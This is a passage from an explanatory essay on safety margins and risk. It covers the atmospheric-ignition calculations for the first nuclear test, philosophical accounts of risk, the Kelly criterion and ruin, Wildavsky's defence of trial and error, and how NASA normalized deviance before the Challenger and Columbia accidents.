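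Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument in Los Alamos National Laboratory's report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated April 1946, nine months after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. If the losses always exceed the gains, the fire goes out. They called the ratio of losses to gains a "safety factor". According to their abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the one disquieting feature is that this ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of only about 1.6.

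Taken alone, 1.6 is barely higher than the safety factor for an aircraft wing. But the physicists had a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they came within a target area about sixteen times larger than experiments had found for related reactions. The ratio also falls to 1.6 only at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb could make a large volume of air. They estimated that a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to do so, and in a fireball that size a further effect would drain energy from the electrons even faster.

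An error as large as the one at Castle Bravo could have used up a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have fallen far short of closing the gap between a real bomb and one the size of a large building. The paper still ended by mentioning a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

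According to a well-known story, Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959 after interviewing him, and later writers disagree about what she reported. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance came out below three in a million. Horgan says Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, which is about nine times smaller and is a result rather than a limit. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. The Los Alamos report cannot settle the matter because it gives a ratio of energies and no probability. The limit should count as unproven, since its only known origin is one magazine article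 written fourteen years after the event.

Even if Compton did set a limit of three in a million, calculated odds alone could hardly have shown that the test met it. If the physics had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have had to stay below 0.3 percent. The physicists had a better reason for confidence, which was that a bomb could heat vastly less air than would have to burn. This left room for their reaction rates to be badly wrong.

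## Whether danger depends on the odds or on how close failure is

Engineers justify safety margins by the chance that an estimate is wrong. Some philosophers have asked whether one person can be in more danger than another even when both face the same odds of disaster and those odds are correct.

Suppose two climbers each have 1 chance in 10,000 of dying on a cliff. The first has no rope, so any slip would kill her, but she has only 1 chance in 10,000 of slipping. The second slips on half her climbs, but dies only if her anchor then fails (1 chance in 50) and a backup anchor fails too (1 in 100). If both get home, many people would say the first had the narrower escape. The Philosophers' Magazine similarly says that the skill of Alex Honnold, who is famous for climbing without ropes, makes a fatal fall unlikely, but that he could easily have one.

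On the probabilistic account of risk, which most writers on the subject take for granted, the two climbers were in equal danger. On the modal account, the first was in more danger, because less would have had to go differently for her to die. ("Modal" is the philosophers' word for anything to do with what could or must happen.)

### Two bombs with the same odds

In *Risk* (2015), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued for the modal account with two imaginary bombs. Each is hidden in a populated area, nobody can find it in time, and it has a 1 in 14 million chance of going off. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery. There are 13,983,816 ways to draw six numbers from 49, which gives the odds.

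The second bomb explodes only if three things all happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (two kilometres), the lowly football club Accrington Stanley must beat Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen must spontaneously speak a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the combined odds are also 1 in 14 million.

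Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, doubts that anyone who knew about the lottery bomb could watch the draw calmly, since it would go off if just a few coloured balls fell a certain way. He sees no such cause for alarm in the coincidence bomb.

To make "could easily happen" more precise, he uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is close if little in the actual world would have to change to reach it. A world where the cup on his desk is slightly further left is close, and one where Paris and Tokyo have swapped places is remote. The risk of an event depends on how little would have to change for it to happen. Unlikely events mostly happen in remote worlds, so probability is usually a good guide to risk, but lotteries are an exception.

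### Knowledge needs a margin too

The idea of closeness has a longer history in the theory of knowledge. Pritchard, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa all defend a safety condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* explains Williamson's version with the example of a cliff, where a walker is in danger of falling only near the edge.

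Lottery tickets suggest that long odds alone are not enough for knowledge. A woman who has not heard the result believes that her ticket lost because the odds against it were 14 million to one. She is right, but most philosophers would say she does not know it, since she would have believed the same thing if she had won. A man who reads the numbers in a reliable newspaper does know that his ticket lost, even though a misprint is more likely than a jackpot.

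Williamson applied the same thought to rough judgments. Suppose a spectator judges by eye that there are fewer than 25,000 people in a stadium, and that she cannot tell apart crowds that differ by 2,000 or less. If 20,000 people are there, she knows she is right, because she would also have been right about any crowd that looked the same. If 24,900 are there, she is right only by luck, because another hundred people would have made her wrong without changing what she saw. Under Williamson's margin-for-error principle, a person knows something in one case only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases. The spectator can therefore know by eye that the crowd is below 25,000 only if it is below 23,000.

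With 22,000 people in the stadium, she knows that there are fewer than 25,000 but cannot know that she knows it. For that, she would have to know that the crowd is below 23,000, which requires it to be below 21,000. An inspector who has to vouch for a bridge is in much the same position, because the bridge may have enough margin to stand but not enough for anyone to be sure of it with the instruments available.

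Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety depends on close worlds rather than on probability. One reason is that people can extend their knowledge by putting facts together. If someone believes a thousand things, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent. But if each belief is true in every close world, so are all of them together. Small doubts then never add up to a large one, which suits a theory of knowledge much better than a theory of risk.

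### Whether closeness is only a clue to the odds

Defenders of the probabilistic account can say that people who fear the lottery bomb more doubt the stated odds. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2019), in *Varieties of Risk*, asked a bookmaker about a ten-goal upset like Accrington Stanley's and were given odds of 5,000 to 1. If the three coincidences were independent and each had those odds, the second bomb would have about 1 chance in 125 billion of going off. It would be some 9,000 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb, so people would be right to feel safer near it.

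Pritchard answers that a mistake about one pair of bombs doesn't affect his argument, because other pairs of the same kind must exist. A longer lottery could match any odds, however small. He is right, but it is less clear that people would still feel a difference between the two bombs if the numbers were believable. Ebert and colleagues treat this as an open question.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that, outside thought experiments, experts' stated odds may be wrong. Closeness to failure is therefore often a sensible clue to the actual odds. A driver half a second behind the next car should distrust any very low estimate of the chance of a crash, because many small things the estimate leaves out could cause one. On this view, closeness to failure matters only as evidence about the odds.

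Yang (2019), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, grants for the sake of argument that people judge risk by closeness, but sees no reason why they should. Over 14 million draws, the lottery bomb would be expected to explode once, and it is hard to see why it should matter how easily that one explosion could happen. Yang imagines a disaster with a 70 percent chance of happening and two possible safeguards. One makes the disaster remote and cuts its chance to 10 percent. The other leaves it close, because it depends on a lottery draw, but cuts its chance to 1 in 10,000. People should obviously choose the lottery. Pritchard can agree, since he does not discard probability, but he must then say how much closeness should count when it conflicts with the odds.

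Ebert and colleagues imagine a third bomb that makes the problem for the modal account worse. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, which has about 1 chance in 1.1 billion. It is 80 times less likely to go off than the first lottery bomb, but six balls still only have to fall a certain way, so the account seems to rate the two as equally risky. If the trigger were five numbers out of 99, the odds would be 1 in 72 million, and the bomb would still be much less likely to go off than the original. But fewer balls would have to fall a certain way, so the account would arguably rate it as riskier.

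### Measuring closeness

Philosophers disagree about what makes a world close. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, those who say they accept the safety condition variously mean danger, similarity, chance or normality, and Williamson is cautious about defining closeness independently. Dutant (2010) argues in *Two Notions Of Safety* that at least two notions are needed. One, counterfactual closeness, concerns what could in fact have happened in the specific circumstances.

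Even if people agreed on the order of worlds, they could use the modal account only to tell which of two risks is greater, not by how much. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, try to fix this by combining closeness with the share of worlds in which the event happens. In their example, five worlds have similarity scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. An event that happens only in the worlds scored 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. The arithmetic works well, but nobody has a method for assigning the scores to worlds such as one in which the Queen speaks Polish.

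The modal account also implies that anything that really happens was at the highest possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Ebert and colleagues picture someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk of asbestos is at its maximum, so the driller cannot judge the risk to be low without also judging that there is no asbestos. The account is therefore little help in deciding whether to drill.

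Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, reports Pritchard's reply that the actual risk can differ from a reasonable assessment based on limited information. Grossi goes further and accepts the strange consequence that a person who gets shot was not safe from being shot. A man who unknowingly lived for more than a month above buried nuclear waste that kills within a month was plainly at high risk, whatever his evidence suggested.

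This is persuasive about waste that was there all along, but less so about a well-guarded plant that fails through a freak chain of accidents, because on the modal account its risk would then be as high as that of a plant with no guards. The problem does not arise for the two climbers, since neither died. The modal account is better for comparing cases in which people escaped harm than for comparing accidents.

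### Risk as what would be normal

Ebert and colleagues propose an alternative, the normic account, on which an event is riskier the more normal it would be. They call an event abnormal if it would need an explanation, which is different from being rare. If a car won't start, that needs an explanation, such as a dead battery. Any particular set of lottery numbers is extremely rare, but nobody needs to explain why it came up. The coincidence bomb could go off only after three events that would all need explaining, so it carries less risk. Because abnormal things do sometimes happen, the driller can call the risk from asbestos low without first deciding that there is no asbestos.

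On both the normic and modal accounts, the risk that at least one of several things will happen equals the largest of the separate risks. Ebert and colleagues count this as an advantage because it supports a natural way of reasoning. If one way of being late for work is low-risk and so is the only other way, people conclude that the risk of being late is low. Criminal courts reason similarly when they require proof of each element of theft separately. Probability does not support this reasoning, because small chances add up.

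Hirvelä and Paterson reply that risks clearly add up. A man who must buy a hamburger if a die lands on 5 or 6 is more likely to have to buy one than a man who must do so only on a 6. This objection is decisive for an engineer. If a plant has 1,000 independent parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one will fail is about 10 percent, so no one should run the plant as if it were only as risky as its worst part.

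Ebert and colleagues think that ordinary talk of risk mixes normality with probability, and that both notions are legitimate. Grossi also wants more than one notion of risk, but keeps the modal one. Hirvelä and Paterson object that anyone who accepts several kinds of risk has to say which one to use when they conflict, a question Ebert and colleagues leave for later. *Three conceptions of risk* rejects both the modal and the normic accounts as guides to decisions.

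### What people judge when the odds are equal

Ebert and colleagues asked 105 UK nationals about Pritchard's two original bombs. Fifty-five said they would rather live near the coincidence bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. But when asked about the risk of an explosion, most said it was equal, and only about a third said the lottery bomb was riskier. Of those who preferred the coincidence bomb, 38 percent judged the risks equal.

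Many people, then, would rather avoid the closer disaster even though they don't think it is more probable. This gives some support to Pritchard's claim about preferences, but little to his claim about what "risk" means. The survey was small and did not test why people preferred one bomb to the other. Some may have disbelieved the odds, and others may have found a lottery draw easier to imagine. Earlier experiments by Robert Goldsmith and Nils-Eric Sahlin found that when people can only lose or break even, some prefer the bet with the less certain odds.

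Pritchard also notes that people judge driving to be about as safe as taking the train, even when they accept that serious injury is much more likely in a car. He admits that drivers overrate their own skill and control. That overconfidence is enough to explain the judgment without considering how close failure is, so the example is weak evidence for his account.

Legal cases provide better evidence that people care about more than probability. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75 percent of the buses on that street. Most people would not hold the company liable, but they are more willing to if a witness who is 75 percent reliable says the bus was blue. Hirvelä and Paterson cite 1992 research by the psychologist Gary Wells, in which mock jurors resisted purely statistical evidence even when they accepted the probability it implied.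 But jurors may simply want evidence about the particular bus, which is not quite the same as wanting error to be remote. In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard propose extending the modal account to negligence, where American courts traditionally compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

### Closeness and the engineer's margin

Engineers can measure some kinds of closeness that philosophers cannot, because they have units such as tons and seconds, but the result depends on the unit. Of the two systems with a reliability index of 4, B is ten times closer to failure than A in tons. In standard deviations they are equally close, but closeness measured this way is just another way to express probability. The modal account captures the distance in tons.

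The normic account captures how accident investigators explain failures. If a driver following half a second behind another car hits it when it brakes, the short gap is enough to explain the crash. If the driver was three seconds behind, investigators will look for another cause, such as failed brakes or a driver who fell asleep. A good margin absorbs ordinary trouble, so only something unusual can cause a failure. The probabilistic account, by contrast, captures how risks add up across many parts.

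Engineers keep a margin mainly because their estimate may be wrong, and none of these accounts fully captures that reason. The lottery bomb is close to exploding, but its odds are hard to get wrong because they come from counting balls. The coincidence bomb is further from exploding, but its odds depend on guesses about three events and on the assumption that those events are independent. If the three events were equally likely, each would need a chance of about 1 in 241 to give 1 in 14 million overall. A hidden cause that made all three happen together could then raise the chance of an explosion to about 1 in 241.

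The same test separates the two climbers. If both really had 1 chance in 10,000 of dying, the climber without a rope was closer to death but no more likely to die. In practice, nobody knows a climber's chance of slipping that precisely. If the unroped climber slips once in 100 climbs, her chance of dying is 100 times the estimate, whereas the roped climber's chance would only double even if she slipped every time. The rope protects less against mistakes about the anchors. If both anchors are fixed in the same rotten rock and always fail together, 1 time in 50, the roped climber's chance of dying rises to 1 in 100.

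## What changes when a failure cannot be recovered from

A safety margin makes a failure less likely. What happens after a failure depends on the room to recover, which is the ability to survive it, learn from it and try again. An activity can have a large safety margin and almost no room to recover, or the reverse.

An aircraft maker can safely bend the wings of a test airframe until they snap, leaving no margin at all, because it can recover from the failure. Nobody is on board, the company can build another airframe, and its engineers learn where the wing gave way and at what load. An airliner in service does have a margin, but if a wing comes off in flight, there is no way to recover.

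Repetition widens the difference between failures that can be recovered from and those that cannot. Suppose a workshop tries a new process 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of failure each time. If a failure costs a week's work, the workshop should expect to lose a total of about a week. If a failure destroys the workshop, its chance of surviving all 100 trials is only 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Gamblers call a loss that ends the game "ruin", and they have worked out how to avoid it.

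### How much to stake on a good bet

Suppose a gambler can bet as often as she likes on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and she wins or loses the amount she stakes. In 1956 John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, showed how to calculate the share of her money to stake each time so that it grows fastest in the long run. His rule is now called the Kelly criterion.

If she stakes a fraction *f*, a win multiplies her funds by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies them by 1 − *f*. Over a long run she wins about 60 percent of her bets, so her funds typically grow with each bet by a factor of

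(1 + *f*)⁰·⁶ × (1 − *f*)⁰·⁴

This is largest when *f* is 0.2. For any even-money bet, the best stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.6 − 0.4. Her funds then grow by about 2 percent per bet. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 bets.

| Stake each time | Funds after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 |
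| 20% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | $78 | about $220,000 |
| 100% | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

A gambler who stakes 40 percent of her money on each bet loses money even though every bet was in her favour and she won 60 of them. If she stakes 10 percent, she still gets three quarters of the best possible growth rate. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) notes that betting too much can lead to ruin, while betting too little slows growth.

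They also call the full Kelly stake "rather aggressive", and a small error in the odds shows why. If the coin actually lands heads only 55 percent of the time, a gambler who stakes 20 percent stops gaining, while one who stakes 10 percent still gains about half a percent per bet. Many gamblers therefore stake only a half or a quarter of what the formula recommends, as a safety margin against a wrong estimate. The estimate may well be too high, since Hakobyan and Lototsky cite a proof that, under a common assumption about investment returns, stakes calculated from past data tend to exceed the true Kelly stake.

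People often do much worse than the formula would. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin they knew would land heads 60 percent of the time. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single toss, and 28 percent of the participants went broke.

### Why the average misleads

If the gambler stakes everything ten times in a row, her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 with each bet, or about 6.2 overall. But she loses everything unless she wins all ten bets, and her chance of doing so is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 1,000 people each tried this with $100 and their own coin, they would end up with an average of about $619, but about six of them would have $102,400 and the other 994 would have nothing.

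An investor who backed all 1,000 gamblers and collected their winnings would care about the average, because the six winners would more than pay for the losers. That works only if each gambler bets on a separate coin. If they all bet on the same coin, the investor would be as likely to be ruined as a single gambler.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which the average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, while almost every player loses about 5 percent a round in the long run. A fair coin has this effect if it adds 50 percent to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40 percent on tails. One heads and one tails multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a loss of 10 percent over two rounds.

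*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that repeating a bet is not in itself a reason to switch from maximising the average to following the Kelly criterion. Someone who values every dollar equally does best, by her own standard, to stake everything every time, however many bets there are. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, note that this holds even if the coin favours her only very slightly. She accepts near-certain ruin in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and her choice involves no mathematical error.

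Most people find this absurd because they don't value money that way. The Kelly criterion suits someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. In an example from *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 matters as much to such a person as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton objected that the rule is wrong for people with other preferences. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that their counterexamples depend on outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero over time, but concedes that real economic decisions may not last long enough for the long run to matter.

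### Betting with a civilization

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to technology in his 2023 essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization". He accepts most technological gambles. Petrol, refrigerants and medicines have all done harm, but he thinks a world where people try such things is far better than one where they don't, and that excessive caution about nuclear power and new housing has done great damage. He objects only to staking everything, which a sensible gambler never does, however good the odds. He argues that developing a technology that could destroy the world, such as superintelligent AI, is a bet of this kind.

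Some readers replied that research is made up of many small projects. Under the Kelly criterion, one would then try a few and expand if they go well. This is a good answer if the early projects reveal the danger of the later ones, but not if the danger appears only at full scale.

Others said that refusing a technology can also risk everything, because the technology might have prevented another catastrophe. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* gives an example of when an all-or-nothing bet makes sense. A traveller has $2.50, needs $5 for the bus and has no other use for money. If someone offers her double or nothing on a fair coin, she should bet all of it, because $2.50 won't pay the fare. The same reasoning would justify a desperate technological gamble, but only for a society already close to ruin.

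Readers also disputed the odds. Opponents of nuclear power had once feared disaster too, and several readers asked why Alexander had written of ruin in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. That figure is the chance of losing at least once in ten tosses of a fair coin. It illustrates how repeated all-or-nothing bets lead to ruin, and is not an estimate of any technology's danger.

A deeper problem with using the Kelly criterion to guide policy is that it values wealth by its logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of ruin, however small, therefore outweighs any possible gain. A gambler can avoid ruin by staking less, but a civilization runs some risk of extinction whatever it does, so the rule, applied strictly, would rate all of a civilization's choices as infinitely bad. The criterion explains why ruin should count for more than an average suggests, but it does not determine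 how much more.

### Trial and error as a source of safety

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky believed that demanding proof of safety in advance makes people less safe. He wrote a letter defending this view within days of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argues that people learn from mistakes, so a rule against trying anything that might go wrong also stops them from learning. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have found the faults. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule. The history of iron bridges partly supports him, since Britain tested its cast iron thoroughly only after the fatal collapse of the Dee bridge.

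His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm, and resilience means coping with harm once it appears and learning from it. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, illustrates both with medicines. Regulators anticipate when they ban a drug until its makers show that it is safe, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases makes a society resilient.

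Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, say that anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as money, knowledge and organization, that help against dangers nobody predicted. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, writes that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. An engineer's safety factor falls between the two strategies, because the designer adds it in advance but doesn't have to know which error it will absorb.

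Wildavsky's theory depends on his "rule of sacrifice," under which the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. When one company's product fails, the others learn from it. Similarly, most of the investor's 1,000 gamblers can go broke without ruining the investor.

He also thought that growth makes people safer, because wealth is the most general resource. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote a calculation by Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. In a review of the book, Katzman (1988) agrees that rich societies are safer on average but doubts that a little more wealth always helps, since people in relatively poor Utah lived longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short adds that public health monitoring, a form of anticipation by governments, is part of the reason people live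 longer.

### What a margin costs

Resources spent on one safety margin are not available for reducing another danger. David Okrent advised the US government on reactor safety. *Book Review*, a review of a history of nuclear regulation, quotes him as saying that anyone who does not pursue safety cost-effectively is "killing people".

Suppose a town could spend $10 million strengthening a dam whose collapse would kill 1,000 people, cutting the yearly chance of collapse from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. That would save one life a century on average. If spending the same money on dangerous road junctions would save one life a year, the junctions are 100 times better value. But the dam's figure comes from a calculation rather than a count of deaths like the one for the roads. If the real chance of collapse is 100 times the estimate, both projects would save the same number of lives. The town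 should probably fix the junctions first and then check the calculation, which costs far less than strengthening the dam.

Extra safeguards can also do harm directly. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warn that the safety systems in a nuclear plant may interfere with one another, so adding more does not always make the plant safer. A society that guards against every disaster it can imagine may also have few resources left for one it did not imagine. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, call this erring "by exhaustion".

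### Where trial and error cannot work

In a passage that Short quotes, Wildavsky says that people must sample the unknown "in small doses". His argument therefore fails when even one dose could be fatal to the whole. The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air had to rely on theory because a test could have been such a dose. Wildavsky recognized these cases, and he and Weiner wrote that when the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

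Trial and error also fails when the harm appears too late. Short points to injuries that take years to appear, and to damage to the natural world that has built up over centuries and may soon be irreversible. Every early trial then looks like a success, so people expand the activity when they should be correcting it.

A third problem arises when all the parts take the same risk. A country that gets all its power from one type of reactor, for example, could lose the whole supply to a single design fault. Wildavsky wanted a variety of energy sources for this reason, and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

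Short also objects that trial and error is unfair, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who profit from the trial. Wildavsky's argument concerns the safety of society as a whole, so it does little to answer their complaint. The unfairness is a reason to care about more than overall safety, but it does not show that trial and error fails to make society safer overall.

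Most hazards, including most reactor accidents, leave enough people and resources to learn from them. Wildavsky feared that talk of catastrophe would be used to block anything new, because people can imagine endless disasters and proving that none will happen is extremely expensive. A reasonable test is whether anyone can describe how a single trial, or many trials with delayed effects, could do large-scale, irreversible harm without smaller trials giving warning in time. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere met that test in 1942, until calculations resolved it. An ordinary new drug does not meet it, and people disagree about whether advanced AI does.

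## How organizations use up their margins without deciding to

Trial and error makes people safer only if they draw the right lesson from each trial. An uneventful year after an organization trims a safety margin is weak evidence that it never needed the margin, because a system with a much smaller margin would usually have had an uneventful year too. Yet when nothing breaks, the obvious lesson is that the margin was unnecessary.

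On most days a safety margin looks unused. Spare strength carries no load and extra inspections find no faults, but both cost money, so someone proposes a small cut. No accident follows, and people get used to the reduced margin. Managers then compare the next proposed cut with current practice rather than with the original design, so it also looks small.

Inspectors check the aircraft part described earlier every 4,000 flights. A visible crack takes 12,000 flights to break the part, so they have three chances to find it. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. The airline stretches the interval to 6,000 flights, which leaves two chances, and some years later to 12,000, which leaves one. A crack is now 100 times as likely to go unnoticed until the part breaks. Yet if only one part in 1,000 ever cracks, an airline with 500 of them still has a 95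 percent chance that none will break. Its safety record would probably look the same under all three schedules, while the savings would show up in the accounts every year.

Some margins are wasteful, and an engineer who knows what a margin is for can often reduce it safely. Further cuts become dangerous when the only argument for them is that the last one did no harm.

### The seals on the space shuttle

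The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. In 1977, four years before the first flight, tests showed that pressure opened a gap at the joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had assumed that pressure would close the joint. Two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center urged a redesign, but NASA rejected their advice. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of a ring. The shuttle landed safely, and NASA kept flying.

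Damage to the rings became more frequent. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found a ring eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said the seal had "a safety factor of three". That April, a ring in a different joint failed to seal at all, and gas eroded the backup ring behind it. NASA formally restricted further launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for each flight.

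On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger because the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints were slow to spring back and fill a gap when cold. No shuttle had launched with the rings below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The next morning the air was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, titled one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

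In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained why the seals had no safety factor. He compared them to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. That bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The designers of the seals had also expected no erosion. Any erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way they did not understand, so they could not use the damage from one flight to predict the damage on the next.

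NASA modeled the erosion by fitting a curve to data instead of working out the physics. Some measurements were twice the curve's value and others were half. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible, which alone would have cut the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5. The model also could not predict the strength of the gas jet, which depended on where holes happened to form in the putty around the joint.

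Engineers accept some damage in service, such as worn brake pads or small cracks in aircraft, but only where they know how fast it grows. NASA did not know how fast damage to the seals would grow.

### How a rule for engines loosened

To see whether the boosters were a special case, Feynman also looked at the shuttle's main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight, and found the same gradual lowering of standards. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the operating time of the engine NASA wanted to certify. Because mechanics kept replacing major parts, NASA came to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines.

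Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, abandoning the factor of two even though a crack had already appeared by that point. Inspectors had last seen those blades uncracked at 1,100 seconds, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150.

Officials defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half that time is 1,900 seconds. Two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but nobody had shown that they always grew that slowly.

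NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

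NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate implies one or two losses.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of these decisions for years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that people had followed NASA's procedures closely, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers reported it, acknowledged a greater risk, studied the evidence and formally concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew, and that conclusion became the starting point for the next review.

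Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat repeated departures from its design limits as acceptable. She was less critical of the managers than Feynman, who wrote that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". But her account is more worrying, because it implies that replacing the managers would not have solved the problem. In her view, schedule and budget pressure mattered mostly because they shaped what everyone had come to see as normal.

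NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During its launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole on re-entry and the shuttle broke up, again killing seven. NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most of the flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the resulting dents between flights, and over the years NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area of the tank dented a booster on another shuttle. NASA continued flying, and Columbia launched two missions later.

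The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had also been expected to prove that launching was unsafe the night before Challenger flew.

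Critics object that such histories are easy to write after an accident. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. NASA's staff dealt with thousands of anomalies, and most of those they accepted never hurt anyone, but an investigator who works back from an accident will pick out the one that did. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to count how often organizations accept departures from their limits without harm, and few have tried.

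The statistician Edward Tufte argued in 1997 that a simple chart of seal damage against temperature would have made the danger obvious. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, replied with three co-authors that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures and used data the engineers did not have that night.

The objection weakens any claim that Challenger's loss was inevitable, but it does not refute Vaughan's account. Boisjoly had warned in writing in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe, so at least some people saw the danger at the time. Seven years before the Columbia accident, Vaughan's book also described NASA's habit of reclassifying unexpected damage as routine, though it could not have been used to predict that foam would be the next fatal example. The theory explains well how people come to accept a danger, but it is a poor guide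 to which accepted danger will kill someone.

### Why the pressure runs one way

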